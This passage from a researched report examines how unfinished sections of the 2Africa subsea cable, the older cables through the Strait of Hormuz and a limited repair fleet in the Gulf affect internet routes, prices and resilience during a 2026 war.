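The June valuation may already have reflected some of the delay, so the full loss could be larger. But an undisclosed buyer was willing to pay over $40 million for part of a cable with no opening date, and presumably expected someone to finish it.

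### Which African journeys work today

2Africa was meant to circle the continent, with the Red Sea, Egypt and the Mediterranean closing the ring in the north. Without the southern Red Sea section, the cable can carry traffic along both coasts of Africa, but that traffic can reach Europe only up the western side.

| Journey | Route on 2Africa | State |
|---|---|---|
| Ghana or Nigeria to Europe | West coast | Available |
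| South Africa to Europe | West coast | Available |
| Kenya to South Africa | East coast | Apparently available |
| Kenya to Europe, short way | Red Sea and Egypt | Blocked by the missing Red Sea section |
| Kenya to Europe, long way | Around the Cape, then up the west coast | Possible |
| Kenya to Qatar, Bahrain or Kuwait | Pearls, through the Strait of Hormuz | Blocked by the unfinished Gulf section |
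| Kenya to India or Pakistan | Pearls, through the Arabian Sea | Shore ends in place; no known through service |

West Africa and South Africa have gained the most so far. London, Ghana, Nigeria and South Africa were due to get service first, according to Techpoint Africa. ATC News' *Mombasa* also lists 2Africa among the cables that land in Kenya. But the blog post *East African Subsea Cable Crisis* (2025) says that the region's internet providers have little choice but to send traffic to South Africa.

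That detour is long. By shipping distances, Mombasa to Marseille is roughly 8,400 km through Suez and 15,600 km around the Cape, a difference of about 7,000 km. Light travels through fibre at around 200,000 km per second, so the extra delay for a signal and its reply is:

2 × 7,000 ÷ 200,000 = 0.07 seconds

A person streaming a film would not notice the delay, because the player stores some of the film in advance. Video calls, games and software running on distant servers are more sensitive to it. This rough estimate covers only the cable distance, and land routes and network equipment would add further delay to a real connection.

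The gap also affects countries on the west coast, because a closed ring would let traffic take the other side when one side fails. In 2024, not long after the Red Sea cuts, four western cables (ACE, MainOne, SAT-3 and WACS) broke off the coast of Côte d'Ivoire, according to TeleGeography's *Network Infrastructure Trends in Africa* (2024). If similar damage cut 2Africa's western side today, the eastern side could not carry the traffic to Europe.

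East Africa has fewer alternative landing sites. TeleGeography's 2024 figures show recent and planned cable landings in the east and north-east concentrated in three locations, while those in the west were spread over more than twelve countries.

### Prices and capacity in East Africa

Carriers usually lease long-distance capacity as a wavelength, a channel of light that carries data at a fixed rate. Available prices suggest that a 100 Gbit/s wavelength costs considerably more in East Africa than in West Africa.

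| Route | Price per month | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lagos to Lisbon on Equiano | Under $20,000 | November 2025 | *African Subsea Cable Trends* (2025) |
| Lagos to Lisbon on 2Africa | $25,000 or more | November 2025 | *African Subsea Cable Trends* |
| Core Africa–Europe route | $32,272 | Late 2024 | TeleGeography |
| Between Marseille, Mombasa and Johannesburg | Over $40,000 | January 2026 | *Subsea Cable Updates For Africa In 2026* |
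| Along the East African coast | $35,000 to $110,000 | March 2025 | *East African Subsea Cable Crisis* |

Only the TeleGeography figure is a median from a research firm. The others come from a blog whose author also offers capacity for sale and has urged readers to buy before prices rise. The author probably knows the market well but has an interest in saying supply is short.

The high prices have other causes besides the missing section. *East African Subsea Cable Crisis* notes that Facebook kept 4 of 2Africa's 16 fibre pairs for itself, leaving 12 for the other owners' traffic and sales. The two other main cables on the coast, EASSy and Seacom, have little capacity by current standards. A newer cable, PEACE, connects Mombasa to Marseille through the Red Sea, but the Chinese carriers selling capacity on it were offering Kenya only long-term purchases, known as indefeasible rights of use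 (IRUs), not monthly leases.

An IRU can be much cheaper over time. The blog advertised one between Mombasa and Marseille at $2.5 million for ten years, which works out at about $21,000 a month before maintenance charges and the cost of borrowing:

$2,500,000 ÷ 120 ≈ $20,800

That is about half the monthly lease price, but a small provider may be unable to raise $2.5 million upfront. East Africa's shortage is therefore partly a shortage of capital, and finishing 2Africa would ease it only if the cable's owners would lease capacity to others.

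Price trends elsewhere give some idea of what a new cable can do. After Equiano opened on the western side, the price between Johannesburg and London fell by 15 per cent a year for three years, according to TeleGeography. Between Marseille and Singapore, a route that depends on the Red Sea, it fell by only 2 per cent a year. Parker (2025), in *European Bandwidth Market*, attributes the slow decline to uncertain supply, including cable faults and indefinite delays to new systems. Over three years, the difference is large:

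Johannesburg–London: 1 − 0.85³ ≈ 39 per cent

Marseille–Singapore: 1 − 0.98³ ≈ 6 per cent

This is fairly good evidence that the blocked route keeps prices up, but it comes from traffic between Europe and Asia. There is no comparable published series for Mombasa, so any estimate of the size of the effect in East Africa is a guess.

Each year of delay does more harm because demand is growing. Africa's use of international bandwidth has grown by more than 40 per cent a year since 2020, according to TeleGeography. At that rate, it doubles in about two years. The blog forecasts that the continent could run short of subsea capacity within two years, though new cables could prevent this. ATC News expects one possible addition, Africa-1, to reach Mombasa by 2027, but it has to cross the same part of the Red Sea.

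### Slower service and forecast losses

The cable cuts provide direct evidence of slower internet in East Africa. Fortune (2024) reported that service was noticeably worse in parts of the region in 2024, although no country lost its connection entirely. TechCentral reported that the damage also disrupted South African providers and their customers. In September 2025, Madory counted at least ten affected countries across Africa, Asia and the Middle East.

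PEACE was then cut near Sudan in October 2025. Cloudflare saw traffic at one Pakistani provider fall to about half its level of a week earlier, but did not report an effect in Kenya. In all these cases, people lost cables they were already using. Bloomberg's statement that the unfinished cables keep speeds lower in under-served countries is plausible, but its report gives no measurements.

Meta also forecasts that 2Africa will contribute up to $36.9 billion to Africa's GDP in its first two to three years of operation. That figure covers the whole system, and Meta does not say how much of it depends on the Red Sea section or on Pearls, so it cannot be used to calculate what the gaps have cost.

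The Gulf gap probably matters less to Africa than the Red Sea gap, because the delay to Pearls postpones a new path from East Africa to Gulf and Indian networks but does not remove any existing service. *Iran-Israel War and Houthi Attacks Halt Meta’s 2Africa Subsea Cable Project* (Okeke, 2026) says that the delay has direct implications for bandwidth costs, cloud access and African data centres, but gives no figures.

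The Gulf gap may still make the Red Sea gap harder to get around. With Pearls in service, a Kenyan provider could in principle have sent traffic north to the Gulf and then over land to Europe. No one seems to have announced such a service for African traffic, and it might have been too expensive. For now, the only route from Kenya to Europe on 2Africa itself is around the Cape.

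## The live cables through the Strait of Hormuz

Until someone finishes Pearls, the Gulf states have to rely on older cables through the same strait. Four are certainly in service: AAE-1, FALCON, Gulf Bridge International (GBI) and TGN-Gulf. A fifth, OMRAN/EPEG, probably is too.

Only a branch of AAE-1 enters the Gulf. The main line runs from Hong Kong to Italy and France, and the branch ends in Qatar, according to Arab News' *Hormuz submarine cables face Iran threat* (2026). FALCON connects India and Sri Lanka to the Gulf, Sudan and Egypt, while GBI links all the Gulf countries, including Iran, according to Reuters' *The Hormuz digital chokepoint* (2026). TGN-Gulf belongs to the Indian company Tata Communications. OMRAN/EPEG connects Oman to Iran and forms the southern end of a mostly overland route through Azerbaijan and Russia to Germany.

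Most of the landings below come from Al Habtoor Research Centre's *What If* (2026), a paper by a think tank in the Emirates.

| Cable | What it connects | Landings in and near the Gulf |
|---|---|---|
| AAE-1, Gulf branch | Qatar with the main line between Asia and Europe | Qatar |
| FALCON | The Gulf with India, Sri Lanka, Sudan and Egypt | Kuwait, Bahrain, Qatar, Saudi Arabia, UAE, Iran, Oman |
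| GBI | The Gulf countries with one another and with India | All the Gulf countries, including Iran |
| TGN-Gulf | The Gulf with Mumbai | UAE, Qatar, Bahrain, Saudi Arabia, Oman |
| OMRAN/EPEG | Oman with Iran | Oman, Iran |

### Five cables, six, seven or seventeen

The most common count of live cables through the strait is five. The International Cable Protection Committee's *Media Enquiries & Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) gives five active "segments", and Steptoe also counts five systems. The committee does not name its five, and they may differ from the five in the table, since it mentions two cables that land in Iran, whereas FALCON, GBI and OMRAN/EPEG would make three.

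FastNetMon's *The Strait of Hormuz & Beyond* (2026), a blog post by a British network security company, also counts five cables, but by adding SEA-ME-WE 5 to the four certain ones. That seems to be a mistake, because SEA-ME-WE 5 lands at Fujairah, on the Emirates' eastern coast, which it can reach without entering the strait. The Maritime Executive's *Why Network Engineers Are Worried About the Strait of Hormuz Crisis* (2026) repeats FastNetMon's count.

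The two published counts of six cover different cables. The maritime intelligence company Windward lists the five cables in the table plus 2Africa, according to CircleID's *Iran Escalates Threats Against Gulf Undersea Internet Cables*. The Gulf section of 2Africa is not in service, so Windward's list supports a count of five live cables. TeleGeography's six must include a cable that is not on Windward's list, because Ynet's *Iran-linked ships spotted hovering over subsea internet cables after threats, report says* (2026) lists 2Africa separately, as one of three systems that TeleGeography regards as under construction. Ynet does not name the six.

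The figure of seven cables comes from Iran. In April, the Iranian news agency Tasnim wrote that at least seven major cables served the Gulf states, according to The Jerusalem Post. In October, Yadollah Javani, a senior IRGC official, said that seven major cables ran beneath the strait itself. If Javani took the number from Tasnim, it may include cables that serve the Gulf states from landing points outside the strait.

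The Al Habtoor Research Centre says 17 cable systems run through the strait but gives no source. Its table lists only 13 systems in the whole region and marks five as Hormuz cables, including the unfinished Pearls. The number may have come from a count of Red Sea cables, since Capacity's *Iran-US war puts subsea cable network on a knife-edge* (2026) had reported a month earlier that 17 cables ran through that sea.

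Five is therefore the best-supported figure for working cables, with a possible sixth that none of these reports identifies.

### Why the cables lie close together

Most operators routed their cables through Omani waters because of long-standing problems with Iran. Noon Post's *A Digital Artery in a Minefield* (2026) adds that rocky ground and strong currents make it hard to bury cable in the strait, and that the Omani side is more suitable. FastNetMon notes that cables from the Arabian Sea typically land in Oman first and then branch out to the other Gulf countries.

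It is less clear whether all the cables stay on the Omani side. In March 2026 Mauldin wrote that they all passed through the strait in Omani waters, but in May he told CNN that FALCON and GBI run through Iranian territorial waters (Salem and Tamimi, 2026, *Iran eyes a new source of power*). Windward repeated the claim about FALCON and GBI in *Gulf Subsea Cable Repairs Pause as Iran Demands 'Protection Fees'*, but it credited CNN, so this is not independent confirmation.

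The two statements may describe different parts of the same cables. FALCON and GBI both land in Iran, so each has to cross Iran's territorial sea, but it could do so on a side branch while the main line stays in Omani waters. The May statement is better supported for the cables as a whole, though the March one may still be right about the main lines through the strait. Public maps cannot settle this because they show stylised routes, and the owners keep the real ones confidential.

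Aris (2026), in *The Strait of Hormuz is also a digital chokepoint*, repeats a stronger claim from the broadcaster Iran International that Iran has never allowed any cable in its territorial sea. That claim can't be right if cables land in Iran.

The exact position of the cables matters for Iran's demand for fees, but it makes less difference to their physical safety, because a ship can drag an anchor on either side of the strait. Separate cables protect a network well only if they fail independently. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of four cables is out of service 5 per cent of the time. If the failures are unrelated, the share of time when all four are out together is:

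0.05⁴ ≈ 0.000006, or about three minutes a year

Now suppose that once in 20 years a single ship cuts all four, and that repairs take six months, as they did in the Red Sea in 2024:

0.5 ÷ 20 = 0.025, or an average of about nine days a year

In this example, the shared corridor makes a complete failure thousands of times more likely, even though each cable is as reliable as before. Buying capacity from several companies does not remove that risk if all their cables lie in the same strip of seabed.

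### How much of the world's traffic uses the strait

Cables through the strait carried less than 1 per cent of the world's international bandwidth in 2025, according to a TeleGeography figure that Salem and Tamimi quote. John Wrottesley of the International Cable Protection Committee told The National (2026) that some media reports had overstated the strait's importance to the global internet.

The share is small because traffic between Europe and Asia mostly uses the Red Sea and does not enter the Gulf, even on AAE-1. Mauldin estimates that the Red Sea accounts for about 3 per cent of global international demand and around 10 per cent of traffic between regions, according to The Straits Times' *Iran has detailed plans to hit Gulf undersea cables if war resumes* (2026).

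The difference between 3 and 10 per cent shows how much depends on the basis of comparison. The lower figure presumably counts all links across borders, including short ones within Europe, which makes any single long-distance route look small. The figure of under 1 per cent for Hormuz seems to use the same broad basis. If its share of traffic between regions were higher in the same proportion, it would still be small:

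1 × (10 ÷ 3) ≈ 3 per cent at most

Several much larger figures are in circulation, but most of them measure something else:

- **17 to 20 per cent** is an estimate of the share of global internet traffic that passes through the Red Sea, in Al Majalla's *US-Iran war threatens the world's digital arteries*.
- **25 per cent** is HGC's estimate of how much of the region's traffic the 2024 Red Sea cuts disrupted.
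- **90 per cent** is the share of international data that travels through all the world's subsea cables, according to Öztürk (2026), in *Rewiring the Internet*.

The figure of about 30 per cent given for the Strait of Hormuz seems to have originally described the Red Sea route. *Dallo stretto di Hormuz dipende anche internet* (Cochrane, 2026) gives it for the route to the Gulf through Egypt and the Red Sea, but its summary places a third of the world's online traffic in the Persian Gulf. The Al Habtoor Research Centre attributes nearly 30 per cent to the Strait of Hormuz, also without a source.

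Tasnim gave an even higher figure, writing that more than 97 per cent of global internet traffic ran through the strait, and Aris repeated this as fact. The figure is probably a garbled version of the share that subsea cables carry worldwide, which most sources put between 95 and 99 per cent.

Mostafa Ahmed, a researcher at the Al Habtoor centre, told CNN that an attack could cause a "digital catastrophe" across several continents and cost India billions. The centre's paper relies on the mistaken 30 per cent figure, so its forecast for the rest of the world is probably too severe. India's connections to Europe depend much more on the Red Sea than on the Strait of Hormuz.

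The cable committee, CNN and Reuters all got the low figure from TeleGeography, so they are not independent sources for it. But TeleGeography specialises in this kind of data, and its figure fits the known routes of the cables.

### What each country would have left

The strait's cables carry a small share of the world's bandwidth, but Ynet and The Jerusalem Post's *Iran suspected of sending ships to map, operate against undersea internet cables* both reported in November 2026 that Iraq, Kuwait, Bahrain and Qatar depend entirely on those cables for their international connections.

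This claim seems to come from an assessment that Windward published on 26 October. According to CircleID, Windward wrote that the four countries have no submarine cable route that avoids the strait. The November reports, which drew on a Financial Times article, left out the word "submarine", which made a correct statement false because, as CircleID had pointed out, land connections offered alternatives.

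Mauldin's review in March found that none of Bahrain, Kuwait, Qatar, the Emirates or Saudi Arabia relied on subsea cables alone. It did not cover Iraq, but Iraq has a land link to Kuwait and, according to FastNetMon, another route north to Turkey.

| Country | Subsea landings outside the strait | Land links |
|---|---|---|
| Qatar | None | Saudi Arabia |
| Bahrain | None | Saudi Arabia |
| Kuwait | None | Saudi Arabia and Iraq |
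| Iraq | None | Kuwait and Turkey |
| UAE | Fujairah, where most of its cables land | Neighbouring countries |
| Saudi Arabia | Red Sea coast, which handles most of its bandwidth | Gulf neighbours and Jordan |
| Oman | Coasts on the Gulf of Oman and the Arabian Sea | UAE |

Qatar and Bahrain look the most exposed, since almost all their traffic would have to cross Saudi Arabia. Qatar would also lose its direct connection to AAE-1. Kuwait is slightly less exposed because it can send traffic south or north.

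For these countries, Saudi Arabia's Red Sea landings would be more useful for reaching Europe than Asia, because cables from Jeddah to Egypt run north, away from Yemen, while those to India have to pass through Bab el-Mandeb. Traffic for Asia could go overland to Fujairah instead, if the land network had enough capacity.

The Emirates are much less exposed because their cables land at Fujairah and do not need to pass through the strait. Aris mistakenly describes these landings as making the Emirates more exposed than their neighbours, while Mauldin treats Fujairah as an advantage. Gulf News' *Iran war* reports that internet users in the Emirates are unlikely to face major disruption. However, Fujairah is close to Iran, and an attack in the Gulf of Oman could damage the cables there.

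Iran would also lose capacity if someone cut FALCON or GBI. That may not deter the Iranian government much, since it kept most of its own population offline for 88 days in 2026. According to Iran International, which Aris cites, the Gulf Arab states depend far more on subsea cables than Iran does.

### Whether the land links could cope

Mauldin warned that the land links might not have enough capacity to replace the subsea cables, and that fighting could damage the land links too. One network, MEETS, runs for 1,400 km along the electricity grid that connects Kuwait, Saudi Arabia, Bahrain, Qatar and the Emirates. FastNetMon explains that the network's fibre is inside a wire at the top of the pylons, which protects it from careless digging.

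Another, the Regional Cable Network, runs about 5,000 km from Fujairah through Riyadh to Amman. Al Habtoor Research Centre gives its initial capacity as 1.2 Tbit/s. That is small beside the design capacity of a single 2Africa fibre pair:

1.2 ÷ 11.25 ≈ 11 per cent

The owners may have added equipment since then. No public figures exist for the spare capacity on the Gulf's land links or for how much of each country's traffic uses the strait, so the shortfall can't be calculated.

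The effect would also vary among internet providers within each country. A provider with capacity on several cables and a land route could move its traffic, while a smaller one that used only one cable might lose its connection.

The margin for error has probably shrunk. Ooredoo told Fortune (2026) that no new capacity had been built for five to seven years, while data flows had grown by about 30 per cent a year. If that is right, traffic has multiplied several times:

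1.3⁵ ≈ 3.7 and 1.3⁷ ≈ 6.3

Existing cables can absorb some of that growth, but more traffic then has to be rerouted when one of them fails. Ooredoo owns Fibre in Gulf, so it has a commercial interest in describing a shortage.

### Traffic during the war

The most useful public measurements come from Cloudflare, an American company that delivers and protects websites. Its Radar service tracks requests and data passing between each country and Cloudflare's network, and often compares them with the week before. A sudden fall suggests that people have lost access.

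Iran had by far the largest fall in internet traffic in the region, and it was deliberate. According to Cloudflare's *Shutdowns, power outages, and conflict* (2026), traffic dropped sharply at about 10:30 local time on 28 February and soon fell to well under 1 per cent of its previous level. Because Iranian networks continued to announce their internet addresses to the rest of the world and a little traffic still got through, Cloudflare concluded that the authorities were filtering traffic, so the blackout is not evidence of a cut cable.

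Access began to return on 26 May. According to *Natural disasters and government interference* (Ohlsen, 2026), traffic reached 40 per cent of its earlier level the next day, peaked at 90 per cent and then settled at roughly 59 per cent. Iraq's three shutdowns in June were also unrelated to cables. The government switched off the internet for about 90 minutes each time to prevent exam cheating.

In the Emirates and Bahrain, Cloudflare recorded more failed connections to Amazon's cloud services from 1–2 March. Drone damage to data centres caused the failures. Such damage can make a website unreachable even when every cable is working.

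Cloudflare's two reviews of January to June 2026 do not mention a cable fault in the Gulf, though they are not complete lists. They do include a problem on the WACS cable in January, which sent traffic in the Republic of Congo to 82 per cent below the expected level, and a fibre cut in June, which reduced traffic in Saint Lucia by about 60 per cent. A cut that isolated Qatar or Kuwait would probably have caused a similar fall.

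A smaller fault would be harder to detect, because traffic volume may hardly change when operators switch to another cable or a land route. Signals can take longer to arrive by the new route, so measuring delay would be a better test. RIPE Atlas, a network of small probes around the world, collects this data, and the IODA project at Georgia Tech monitors outages. Neither they nor Kentik seem to have published an analysis of Gulf delays during the war.

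Data kept moving through the cables under the Red Sea and the Strait of Hormuz even as the war disrupted shipping in both places. Capacity nonetheless wrote in early March that the war had already closed both data chokepoints. Doug Madory of Kentik warned that closing both at once would be a "globally disruptive event", according to RBC-Ukraine.

There is also little evidence for reports of severe congestion. FastNetMon describes AAE-1 as overloaded and says TGN-Gulf is "widely claimed" to be at its maximum design capacity, but it gives no measurements for either. The same post describes Blue-Raman as fully operational, although Mauldin had listed its Raman half among the delayed cables a month earlier. The older cables may well be busier than before the war, but FastNetMon's post is not reliable evidence of how much busier.

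### No publicly known cut

No public report describes a deliberate or accidental cut to a Gulf cable between 28 February and early December 2026. Reuters wrote in late April that the cables had so far escaped damage, and Cochrane wrote the same about cables in the strait in late May. In October, two Iranian security officials told Reuters that Iran had detailed plans to attack cables if the war resumed, but did not claim that it had already attacked any. CircleID reported that a video from later that month showing explosions on Gulf cables was AI-generated.

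An ordinary fault may still have gone unreported. The International Cable Protection Committee counts 150 to 200 faults a year on about 1.8 million km of cable worldwide. Taking the middle of that range gives:

175 ÷ 1,800,000 ≈ 1 fault a year for every 10,000 km

The working cables together probably run for several thousand kilometres inside the Gulf, and faults are more common in shallow, busy waters. One or two faults in nine months would not be surprising. Owners often don't disclose a fault if they can reroute the traffic, but the loss of several cables at once would be much harder to hide.

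## Repairing cables inside the Gulf

Even an ordinary cable fault needs a repair ship, and in March 2026 the company responsible for repairs in the Gulf had only one there. The work is routine. War mainly delays its start, because the ship needs permission, insurance and a reasonably safe place to stay still for several days.

### How a repair works

Engineers on land start by locating the fault. They send pulses of light into the fibre from a landing station and time the reflection from the break. At 200,000 km per second, a reflection that returns after a thousandth of a second puts the break 100 km away. The sum divides by two because the light travels out and back:

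200,000 × 0.001 ÷ 2 = 100 km

If the fibre is intact but seawater has reached the metal conductor that carries power, the engineers use electrical tests instead. ITU warns that such faults can be hard to locate on cables with branches, with the position sometimes uncertain by kilometres. FALCON and GBI both have many branches.

The maintenance company then finds a free ship, plans the work, applies for permits and loads spare cable. The spare has to match the original closely, and an owner without a match may wait months for new cable. A few manufacturers make over 95 per cent of the world's supply.

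At the site, the crew drags a hook called a grapnel along the seabed, or sends down a remotely operated vehicle, to find the cable and bring it on deck. They cut out the damaged stretch and splice in a new one, with a joint at each end. The ship has to hold its position for at least 24 hours for each joint. The crew then lowers the cable, buries it again and runs a final test.

| Stage | Usual duration, according to ITU | What war can add |
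|---|---|---|
| Locating the fault | 1–3 days | Little, if the landing stations still work |
| Preparing the ship | 3–5 days | Waits for permits, insurance and naval clearance |
| Sailing to the site | 2–5 days | A closed strait |
| Finding and lifting the cable | Hours to several days | Mines and munitions on the seabed |
| Splicing | 1–3 days | Danger to a ship that cannot move |
| Reburying the cable | 1–2 days | The same dangers as the two previous stages |
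| Final test | Under 1 day | Little |

These stages take between about eight days and a little over three weeks in total, but many owners wait longer. *You've Read About Submarine Cable Breaks. Now Read About the Repairs* (Mauldin, 2025) describes a break near Taiwan that engineers detected in late January. The repair ship took several weeks to arrive, and the cable was working again by early March.

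### What war adds

Permits are slow even in peacetime. In Scientific American's *Iran’s cable threats expose the aging fleet that fixes the Internet*, Sheryl Ong of Global Marine, a British company with its own cable ships, said that getting a government's permission to enter its territorial sea can take a month or more.

The shipowner and its insurers then have to accept the risk, and Reuters reports that fighting and mines may affect both decisions. Insurers commonly sell extra war cover for about a week at a time. A tanker that passes through quickly may need it only once, but the owner of a repair ship that stays for three weeks would have to keep renewing it, possibly at a higher price each time.

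A repair ship outside the Gulf also has to enter through the Strait of Hormuz. On 7 April 2026 JMIC, a naval information centre for merchant shipping, counted nine vessels passing through the strait in 24 hours, compared with about 138 a day before the war. It had recorded 29 attacks and other incidents in the region since 1 March.

A repair ship already inside the Gulf does not have to pass through the Strait of Hormuz, but it is still in danger. The Maritime Executive's *Tanker Hit Multiple Times in Arabian Gulf, Casualties Reported* (2026) describes an attack in October, hundreds of miles from Hormuz. Mines and unexploded munitions are especially dangerous for crews that have to drag a grapnel along the seabed. Mauldin told Reuters that the seabed survey needed after the war would also have to check for sunken ships.

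Interference with satellite navigation also makes repairs harder. Cable ships hold their position with computer-controlled thrusters, which usually rely partly on satellite signals. On 4 August, JMIC (2026) was still reporting recurrent interference in the Gulf and rated the threat to shipping in the region as "severe". Crews can use other positioning methods, such as acoustic beacons on the seabed, but these take time to set up.

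Crews on land would replace the equipment in a wrecked landing station, so that repair would not need a ship. Mike Constable of the consulting firm Infra-Analytics told Scientific American that landing stations are more exposed than cables because drones can reach them. Iran could also attack them without necessarily cutting its own connections.

### E-Marine and the one ship in the Gulf

E-Marine, based in the Emirates, handles cable repairs in the Gulf. On 13 March 2026 it operated five ships, according to Mauldin, who located them with AIS data. One was inside the Gulf, and the others were in the Red Sea and the Indian Ocean. If the Strait of Hormuz was closed to the other four, every repair inside the Gulf would depend on that one ship.

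The latest public count seems to be Scientific American's, published after Iran floated its fee plans in May. It also reported one repair ship inside the Gulf, but it may have relied on the March figure. E-Marine could have moved ships in or out since then, particularly while the strait was partly open in the summer.

ITU lists only two of the five ships under E-Marine's maintenance agreement, so the other three may spend much of their time laying cable or working under other contracts instead of standing by for repairs.

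Cable owners in many other regions have more backup because they share the cost of standby ships through a maintenance zone, and some zones lend each other ships. In 2013 all the repair ships for South East Asia and the Indian Ocean were busy when another cable failed, so the owner borrowed one from the zone around Japan, Korea and China. ITU says such loans typically save 10 to 14 days. E-Marine is not a member of that scheme, and a borrowed ship would still have to enter the Gulf through the strait.

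Other local vessels may be able to make repairs. ASN's installation ship Ile De Batz was also inside the Gulf in March, and many such ships can repair cables, but ASN had already told customers that it could not work there safely. Barges might also be able to repair faults close to shore. In February 2023 a container ship dragged its anchor across four cables near Shantou in China, in water less than 15 m deep, which was too shallow for an ordinary cable ship. The maintenance company hired a local barge, which arrived within a week, and all four cables were working again within three weeks.

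The Gulf's oil industry uses many barges and support vessels, so something similar might be possible there. However, the company in Shantou had checked suitable vessels in advance, and no such arrangement seems to be public for the Gulf. A barge would also be much less useful in the deeper parts of the Gulf.

### The world's repair fleet

Cable faults are common and mostly accidental. Of the 150 to 200 that occur worldwide each year, fishing gear and anchors cause 70 to 80 per cent, according to International Cable Protection Committee figures cited in Scientific American. Mauldin's 2025 article gives a share of two-thirds. About 1 per cent of faults are intentional, according to committee data cited by Steptoe.

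Scientific American counts about 60 ships that lay and maintain cables, of which fewer than 20 do only repairs. ITU counts about 70 ships that could do repairs and 20 to 25 that are committed to them by contract. The totals probably differ because ITU includes some old ships that are no longer in active service. Its list of maintenance agreements has 14 ships in shared zones and 10 under private contracts, including E-Marine's two. That gives an average of about seven repairs per ship each year:

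175 ÷ 24 ≈ 7

At two to three weeks each, seven repairs would keep a ship busy for 14 to 21 weeks a year. The fleet therefore has some spare capacity on average, but much of it is far from where repairs are needed. Constable said that a couple of ships in the Pacific do only two repairs a year, while other regions have much heavier demand. Africa has one permanently stationed repair ship, in Cape Town, which needs more than ten days to reach the north of the continent.

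ITU's figures suggest that slow permits delay repairs more than a shortage of ships does, although ITU also describes the fleet as too small for current demand. The average time before a repair starts rose from under 20 days in 2012 to over 50 in 2024, while the numbers of ships and repairs stayed about the same. ITU gives slow permits as the main reason. In the United Kingdom, which authorises repair ships in advance, the average is about eight days.

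The shortage of ships could worsen as the fleet ages. Many repair ships date from the 1980s and 1990s, and older ships need more time in dry dock, which cuts their availability by 15 to 20 per cent. According to Mauldin, about two-thirds of maintenance ships will reach the end of their service lives by 2040, while the total length of cable grows by 48 per cent. He estimates that 15 replacements and five additional ships would cost roughly $3 billion, or $150 million each. ITU puts the cost of a new repair ship at $100 million to $150 million.

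Cable owners spend $4 billion to $5 billion a year on new cables but have been reluctant to commit money to repairs. Contracts for shipowners in the zone around Japan, Korea and China used to last 15 years, which helped the shipowners borrow to buy new ships. The term was later cut to five years, and banks became less willing to lend.

### Four faults and one ship

Suppose that a damaged tanker drags its anchor across four cables inside the Gulf. One ship repairs them in sequence, and each repair takes two to three weeks. The last cable returns to service after:

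4 × 2 = 8 weeks, or 4 × 3 = 12 weeks

The table compares this with other cases. The final row adds a 22-week wait, about as long as Red Sea repairs took to begin in 2024.

| Ships available | Wait before work starts | First cable back | Last cable back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four | None | 2–3 weeks | 2–3 weeks |
| Two | None | 2–3 weeks | 4–6 weeks |
| One | None | 2–3 weeks | 8–12 weeks |
| One | 22 weeks | 24–25 weeks | 30–34 weeks |

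Even in peacetime, nobody would expect four repair ships to arrive at once. One or two would be more realistic.

The estimate for a single ship is also rather pessimistic if the breaks are close together, because the ship only has to prepare and sail once. Work at the site takes roughly two to nine days per cable, if lifting the cable takes no more than three. On that basis, one ship could repair all four cables in about three to seven weeks. The repairs at Shantou were at the fast end of that range.

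A second ship would therefore shorten repairs, but probably only by weeks. A long wait for safe access could delay them by months, and extra ships would not shorten that wait. The main danger of relying on one ship is that it could break down or be attacked, because no replacement could reach the Gulf while the strait was closed.

### The reported repair pause of May 2026

In May 2026 several outlets reported that ASN had paused repairs in the Gulf because Iran was demanding fees from cable owners. The claim came from Windward's *Alcatel Pauses Gulf Subsea Cable Repairs as Iran Demands ‘Protection Fees’*. An Iranian military spokesman had announced the fees on 9 May, and The National reported Windward's view that the announcement had prompted ASN to pause all repairs in the region. ASN had not responded to the newspaper. Iran International's *Alcatel pauses subsea cable repairs in Persian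 Gulf as Iran plans fees* (2026) repeated the claim, citing only Windward.

Windward cited ASN's force majeure notices as evidence, but the fee demand can't have caused them, because Bloomberg had reported them on 12 March, eight weeks before the spokesman announced the demand. Total Telecom's *War in Iran sees 2Africa's Pearls extension paused* and Tom's Hardware's *Iran conflict delays Meta's 2Africa undersea cable project* both gave the war as the reason. Both articles were about laying Pearls and did not mention repairs, which E-Marine handles in the Gulf.

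Windward later changed its page to refer to unnamed "cable-laying operators" instead of ASN, without explaining the change. The new wording implies that several companies sent notices, although ASN seems to be the only one publicly reported to have done so. All three Red Sea cables cut in 2024 returned to service that year, but both versions of the page describe them as still only partly repaired.

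Windward probably mistook the March notices for a response to the May demand. None of the notices are public, though, so ASN could have sent more in May, or the March ones could cover some maintenance work. There is no good evidence that ASN paused repairs because of the fees, and no publicly known fault from that period was waiting for a ship.

Repair ships were still in real danger, and Windward's broader argument does not depend on the claim about ASN. Windward suggests that Iran could gain more from obstructing repairs than from cutting cables, because owners who refused to pay would risk having every future fault go unrepaired. The Iranian news agency Tasnim had already called for Iranian companies to have exclusive control of repairs.

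Better evidence of such an intention came in October, when the Iranian officials who told Reuters about plans to attack Gulf cables also said that Iran intended to prevent repairs, according to Ynet's *Iran plans to cut Gulf internet cables and block repairs* (2026). They did not explain how. Threatening a single stationary repair ship would probably be enough, since its owner and insurers could withdraw it even if Iran never attacked.

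### The advisory body's recommendations

ITU and the International Cable Protection Committee set up the International Advisory Body on Submarine Cable Resilience in 2024 to look for ways to make cables more resilient. Its members agreed on their recommendations in February 2026, shortly before the war, and approved the full report on 10 July, according to ITU's *International Advisory Body approves landmark report to strengthen submarine cable resilience* (2026). The body's *Porto Declaration on Submarine Cable Resilience* (2026) describes the recommendations as non-binding.

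On permits, the body encourages governments to:

- publish their requirements and deadlines, and ask for less information for a repair than for a new cable
- appoint a single office to deal with cable companies, and list it in a public directory
- approve repair ships and their crews before a fault occurs
- exempt repair ships from rules that reserve coastal work for national vessels, and spare parts from customs duties

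Some countries already do this. Singapore has cut its approval time for repairs from a week to between three and five working days, and Malaysia has permanently exempted foreign cable ships from its rules on coastal shipping.

The body recommends incentives for companies to add ships and spare parts, including in high-risk areas. It also wants maintenance zones and private operators to lend each other ships, and cable owners to sign longer contracts so that shipowners can finance new ships. For faults close to shore, it suggests agreements with local contractors like the one used at Shantou. Other recommendations cover training, 24-hour contact lists and joint exercises.

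Several of these would be useful in the Gulf, where one cable can cross the waters of several states. The Arab governments could approve E-Marine's ships in advance and arrange for local barges without an agreement with Iran. That would save time after an ordinary fault or during a lull in the fighting. But none of the repair recommendations offers a way to insure a ship in a war zone or guarantee its safety while it works.

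## Iran's demand for permits and fees

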